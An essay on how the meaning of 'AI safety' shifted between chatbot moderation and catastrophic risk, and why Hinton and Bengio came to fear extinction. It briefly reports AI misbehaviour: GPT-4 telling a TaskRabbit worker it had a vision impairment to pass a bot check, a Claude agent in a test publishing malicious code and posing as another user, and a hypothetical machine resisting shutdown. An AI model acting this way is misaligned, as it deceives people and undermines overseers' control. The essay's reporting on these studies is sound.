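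OpenAI trained GPT-4 with a method from alignment research, much as Christiano and his colleagues had trained systems on people's choices between video clips. Workers ranked GPT-4's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for answers that the second model rated highly. OpenAI told the workers to favour refusals of certain requests. It also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against written rules, for example to tell a plain refusal from an evasive one. One result was that GPT-4 declined questions about money laundering.

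Someone could do this kind of safety work for a long time and rarely encounter a threat of mass death. Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts and their answers to train and test Llama Guard. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning. Only 166 (2.5%) fell under guns and illegal weapons, the category that includes biological and chemical weapons.

The problem also doesn't clearly get worse as models improve, though the first account requires that it does. Google's LaMDA team found that larger models were neither more nor less toxic, and noted that another group had found the same. Fine-tuning on safety ratings did help. An engineer who saw that result would have little reason to extrapolate to catastrophe. OpenAI did identify one everyday problem that probably grows with capability: people trust a model too much once its mistakes become hard to spot.

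The engineering framing probably didn't cause the milder meaning to spread, since companies would have had to moderate their chatbots even if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had never appeared. But the framing may have made it easier for companies to call that work "AI safety". One long-standing member of the field recalls that people adopted the term around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable, by including problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Once the term covered such problems, it was hard to object when companies also applied it to stopping chatbots from producing insults.

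### Severe harms under the same name

OpenAI, a leading company, was already treating loss of control as a safety problem in its GPT-4 report, two years before AILuminate left it out. Anyone who claims that the term drifted has to account for this. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, access to early versions of the model to test whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources. In one task, the model contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The Center found these versions ineffective at replicating on their own, though it could not fine-tune them or test the final version.

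OpenAI has since used both meanings together. It described "safety training to prevent disallowed content" for GPT-5, and also rated one of the GPT-5 models High for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In August 2026, it gave disallowed content and mental health as examples of its safety evaluations for two GPT-5.6 models, which it rated High for cybersecurity as well as for biology and chemistry.

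A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opened with a severe risk, the model's ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The full report (OpenAI, 2026) also includes alignment evaluations.

Preventing harmful content and preventing catastrophe require very different standards of reliability. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs, or a little over three "nines" of reliability, the measure Hendrycks and Mazeika used. A company might accept that rate of violations for insults, but it would be far too high for a failure that could kill millions of people.

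Legislators have also used "safety" to refer to severe harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury.

In lawsuits over chatbots and children, by contrast, safety usually means protecting one vulnerable person in a conversation. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Content harms can be as grave as any other for the people they affect, but they differ from catastrophe in scale.

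The narrow technical usage is also still in use. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026) used "AI safety models" to mean classifiers that detect unsafe prompts and answers. When applied to posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky, these specialised models did no better than general-purpose ones and tended to flag harmless posts.

Whether any of this is drift depends on where the history begins. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, begin with safety engineering, which deals with harms to human health, property and the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has since expanded to cover milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, including both systemic injustice and existential risk. An aviation engineer could therefore see extinction as a later addition to "safety", just as a reader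 of Bostrom would see bias.

### Complaints about the word

By March 2024, when Albergotti's article appeared, people with different concerns were unhappy with the term "AI safety". Yudkowsky told him that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans were different projects and needed different names. He suspected that people who worked on bias were broadening the term to end efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Mike Solana, an investor and critic of content moderation, thought the confusion benefited people preoccupied with diversity.

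Alondra Nelson, who had led work on a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", gave Albergotti the opposite account. She said that academics first defined the problem of safe algorithms, that trust-and-safety teams built on their work, and that the definition had always been broad. In her view, the newcomers were the people who wanted to restrict the word "safety" to future advanced systems.

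Some of those who feared extinction tried a blunter name. MIRI (2023) published an essay in March of that year that used "AI notkilleveryoneism" as another term for alignment. The name makes the concern hard to misunderstand, but even some sympathisers found it too silly to spread, and it has not replaced "AI safety".

One online essay also objected on practical grounds, arguing that calling content filters "safety" made outsiders, especially open-source developers, dismiss the whole field. The label could also create a false sense of security, since the model can still produce the harmful outputs that a filter hides. A reader doubted that filters had done much damage to the field's reputation, because the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety was much older than the filters.

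### Two governments drop the word

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to Meyer (2025), its original purposes included addressing AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and the possibility of losing control of a superintelligent AI, with some attention to misinformation and bias. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

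Kyle said in a ministerial statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. These included weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He added in a letter published by UK Parliament (2025) that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025), but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier attention to bias.

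Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The American AI Safety Institute had an even wider remit, which Albergotti described as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and said the new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a year later would establish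 a Center for AI Security and Innovation, again without "safety" in the name.

Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the tests for dangerous capabilities, so they were distancing themselves from work on bias and speech rather than work on severe harm. One person at a 2024 meeting of White House advisers had worried that the broad definition would make "AI safety" synonymous with what conservatives called "woke AI", and Lutnick's reference to censorship suggests the worry was justified.

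The two governments treated loss of control differently. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with such risks. Lutnick's statement does not mention risks from the models themselves.

### Safety jobs and beliefs

Kyle said the British institute's work would not change. If so, its staff stopped being called "safety" researchers without changing their tasks or opinions. Job titles at companies can mislead in the same way.

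Suppose a company has 300 safety staff, of whom 200 work on refusals and moderation, 60 on dangerous capabilities and 40 on alignment. If 10% of the first group, half of the second and 80% of the third are worried about catastrophe, the company has 82 worried safety staff. Counting all 300 would overstate the number more than threefold. Counting only the alignment team would give 40, which includes eight people who aren't worried and misses 50 in the other groups who are.

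These percentages are invented because nobody seems to have surveyed industry safety staff about catastrophe and separated their answers by type of work. Bensinger's 2021 survey covered only long-term researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI, and Field's few industry respondents did not necessarily work on safety. There is almost no evidence about how people who write refusal rules and train content classifiers view catastrophe.

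Researchers' tasks don't show whether they worry about catastrophe, since an engineer may study jailbreaks to prevent a biological attack or only to spare their company embarrassment.

Even the labels people choose for themselves are unreliable. According to a colleague, one of the British institute's first research directors called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. The colleague also recently spoke to someone who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thought this person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

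## Senior researchers who warned of extinction in 2023

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had never worked mainly on safety, began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. They had spent decades developing neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. Their warnings suggest that researchers may have come to worry about catastrophe because of progress in AI, and that the way advocates had presented safety made little difference.

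### Hinton and digital intelligence

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015, when he talked to Bostrom at a meeting that Raffi Khatchadourian described in the *New Yorker*. He did not expect machines to match people before 2070, but he feared that governments would use AI to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such machines, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

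He therefore already accepted an important premise of the argument for catastrophe, but in 2023 he came to think it would matter sooner. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan's report on a conference that May, but at the conference he described AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and he made the news public on 1 May.

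His main reason was a difference between digital and biological intelligence. Engineers can run many identical copies of a model, let each learn from different data, and combine what they learned by averaging the changes to their internal numbers. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring, so people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language.

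Bengio later put the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. If a model contains a trillion 16-bit numbers, passing on one full set of changes to them would take about 13,000 years at that rate, but under three minutes over a connection that carries 100 billion bits per second.

Hinton also told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. He thought the models might therefore have a better way of learning than the brain does.

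Neither argument starts from a fault in a present system, although the first account would lead one to expect that. Hinton became alarmed because the systems worked so well.

He had done a little practical safety work, co-writing a paper in 2017 on making a neural network's decisions easier to explain and another in 2018 on detecting adversarial images. But the reasons he gave in May 2023 were about the power of digital models, not these problems.

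His later recollections are less reliable than the 2015 record. In November 2026, at a lecture series named after him, he said that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people (Shivaune Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). That may have been the assumption behind the research, but it doesn't match what he told Bostrom.

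### Bengio's slower change

In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had come across the argument for catastrophe at least four years earlier, when he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's reasoning about machines whose aims differ from people's, and became more aware of the possible danger. But he still thought AI research was going well and existential risk would matter only in the distant future. At that point, he shared the concern only in the weakest of the four senses.

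At that time, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He also thought it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so he doubted that anyone could design safety mechanisms for it yet. Amodei had heard a similar objection from his colleagues and wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly to answer it. Bengio was glad that some people studied safety, but he continued his own work on deliberate reasoning.

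When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computation and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that reasoning would require ingredients that existing methods lacked, and he had been working for more than two years on a method that might supply them. If existing methods could get this far without those ingredients, human-level AI might be close. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

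The adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring, according to Time. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He worried that criminals could cheaply adapt a harmless model to do harm, and that people could lose control of systems acting on their own. He also took up Hinton's point about digital hardware, crediting a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May.

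As his concern grew, Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Safety research did influence him, but mostly after ChatGPT had given him a reason to read it. Russell's book, the earlier influence he names, makes an explicit argument about superhuman machines, which is very different from treating safety as a set of near-term engineering problems.

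Bengio had worked more on present harms than Hinton had. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022, and worked on biases that could cause discrimination. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. His career is a good test of Baum's suggestion that researchers who take an interest in AI's near-term effects will go on to think about future generations. Several years of such work did not make him worry about catastrophe, though it may have made him more willing to question his own research once ChatGPT appeared.

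Bengio has since judged his earlier self more harshly. In a Transformer essay urging employees to leave the leading AI companies, he wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm (Bengio, 2026). Supporters of the engineering framing had also suspected that researchers resisted the argument for reasons other than logic. They proposed respected colleagues and gradual exposure as the remedy, but these do not seem to have been enough for Bengio. He thanked 15 people in the August 2023 essay, including Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who both worked on alignment. They may have influenced him, but the thanks don't show when or how.

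### Russell and LeCun

Russell was concerned about AI long before ChatGPT. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their AI textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2014 he warned in a newspaper article, with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, that success might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The textbook and the article both came before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so he fits the third account.

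Russell's technical work was close to one of that paper's main subjects. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published a method for machines to work out someone's goals from their behaviour. Russell later proposed that machines should learn what people want in roughly this way, and became one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. Ng, his co-author, however, compared the same worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

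LeCun had the same evidence and arguments as Bengio, but they did not persuade him. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate came from evolution and that an intelligent machine need not have it. Russell disagreed in a public Facebook debate that also included Bengio. He gave the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to stop people from switching it off because it could not fetch the coffee once it was off. LeCun thought that people clever enough to build such a machine would have the sense to include safeguards. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed gave the same reply.

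In 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still thought fears of extinction were unfounded. He believed that language models understood too little of the physical world, and planned too poorly, to reach human-level intelligence on their own. Progress in AI therefore cannot explain the change by itself, since its effect depended on what researchers expected to follow. LeCun saw a much less direct path from GPT-4 to superhuman machines than Hinton did. His employer may have influenced him, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar commercial interests and still signed a warning about extinction.

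Among the wider group of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, expectations of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not rise. Respondents estimated that probability on the assumption that such machines would exist, so it could easily miss greater worry of the kind Hinton and Bengio reported, which was mostly about when the machines would arrive.

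### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

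Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Russell, Norvig, and the chief executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Many other signatories studied climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics and had no special knowledge of machine learning.

The sentence leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, what would cause it, and what to do about it. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could reasonably sign, since that chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A signature was therefore good evidence that a researcher was willing to treat the danger as serious in public, but weak evidence that they thought extinction was likely.

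It was also weak evidence of a recent change of mind. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took severe risks seriously, meaning that the experts would know this about one another. Suppose 30 researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, but each expects the others to laugh. All 30 stay silent until they see Hinton's name on a list, and then they sign. The number who are publicly worried rises from zero to 30, although none of them has become more worried. Something like this could have happened across the profession, since half of the researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

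Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories came from robustness, fairness or interpretability. The Center classed 29 of the first 50 people listed on its page as AI scientists. At least three of those 29 had done well-known work on robustness: Hendrycks, Ian Goodfellow and Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley who co-wrote a paper on fooling classifiers with stickers on stop signs. Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later joined Gyevnar in arguing that AI safety should not require a belief in existential threats, a view compatible with wanting governments to take extinction seriously.

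At least three of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" signed too. Amodei and Schulman are among the first 50 names, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Olah among Anthropic's signatories. There is little earlier evidence that Olah worried about catastrophe. His signature shows that he was willing to treat extinction as a serious risk by 2023, but he could have come to that view before the 2016 paper or at any time in the seven years after it.

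Even a full count by research area would be hard to interpret without knowing whom the Center invited. Song and Steinhardt, for example, had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate, so robustness researchers might be overrepresented because the organiser knew them. There also seem to be no systematic interviews with signatories about why they signed. The most detailed explanations come from people like Bengio, who were already writing and speaking about the subject.

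### What safety researchers contributed

Safety researchers may have indirectly made a change of mind easier to express by preparing arguments and building contacts and an organisation. The Center had run workshops and prizes for practical safety research in 2022, and it lists the Statement beside them on its field-building page. So Hendrycks already had a staff and a network when Hinton and Bengio spoke out. In its LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center said it hoped the statement would make extinction more acceptable to discuss publicly.

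The timing limits how much this can explain Hinton's and Bengio's change. Bengio had signed the pause letter two months before the statement, and Hinton had announced his departure from Google four weeks before it. Hinton, at 75, and Bengio, a professor, were famous and secure enough to speak without the Center's help. The statement would have been more useful to a junior researcher who feared looking foolish, because their names were at the top. The founders of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had worried about extreme risks from the beginning, so the institute did not grow out of the engineering framing.

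Arguments about losing control of AI may have mattered more. Without the idea that people might lose control of a highly capable machine, a researcher impressed by GPT-4 could have worried only about jobs, fraud and propaganda. Bengio got that idea from Russell by 2019, and Hinton had discussed it in 2015 with a journalist who was profiling Bostrom. If this earlier exposure helped them to see GPT-4 as a step towards catastrophe, safety advocates and technical progress both contributed to their worry. But LeCun also knew the idea and did not become worried, so exposure alone wasn't enough. The people who supplied the idea had mostly argued openly about superintelligence.

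Practical safety research played its clearest role after 2023, when it gave both men concrete examples. At the November 2026 lectures, Hinton and Christiano shared the stage and described training on people's ratings as a temporary fix. Hinton said that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended, which is close to the problem of reward hacking that Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors had set out ten years earlier. Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete a task, then posed as another user to persuade a suspicious human to accept it. Hinton had argued mainly from the advantages of digital hardware in 2023, but by 2026 he could also point to systems that misbehaved.

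### Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Neither man has become less worried. Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed that figure as unscientific. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In September 2026 he briefed American senators. He has warned that even without malicious people, AI might adopt intermediate goals that lead it to get rid of humans (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

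Bengio changed his research as well as his opinions. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It is developing an AI that does not pursue goals of its own, and a formal safety case it published in 2026 supports using such a system to watch other models and block them, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Bengio wrote that October that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work. Reorganising the last part of a successful career around a danger is much stronger evidence of worry than signing a one-sentence statement.

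Bengio began to fear catastrophe and then took up a technical safety problem through LawZero, a practical engineering project. The engineering framing was meant to lead researchers the other way, from technical problems to concern about catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio have also supported more immediate measures. In October 2026 they and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record cases in which containment fails.

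A year earlier, in October 2025, both had backed a much stronger measure by signing a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. People could support the ban because they feared extinction, unemployment or the loss of human dignity.

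People who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but kept building the technology they might want to slow down. Three months later, Bengio told employees who put safety first that it was time to leave.

### A statement that opposing camps could sign

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised another statement, this time against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees. The Center published it the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

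The signatories included Hendrycks, Krueger and Nate Soares, who all fear that AI could cause human extinction. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dellinger (2026) explained in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon was worried Anthropic would use safety rules to hold back its competitors. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Verdon's movement, signed as well. Constantin (2026) quoted Hendrycks in *‘Not a safe AI company’* as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

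The statement attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so signatories do not have to believe it. They can sign because they think the danger is real and the company is reckless, or because they think the danger is imaginary and the company is hypocritical or too powerful. The 2023 Statement is better evidence of belief because its signatories declared in their own name that extinction was a risk worth reducing. Even so, a chief executive might have signed it partly to look responsible or to influence future regulation.

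A missing signature can be just as misleading. Hendrycks wrote that many safety groups privately agreed with the 2026 statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly available AI models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the wording too strong. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not listed on the statement's website that month. Two days after the statement was published, Hinton told Channel 4 News that he was pleased Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).
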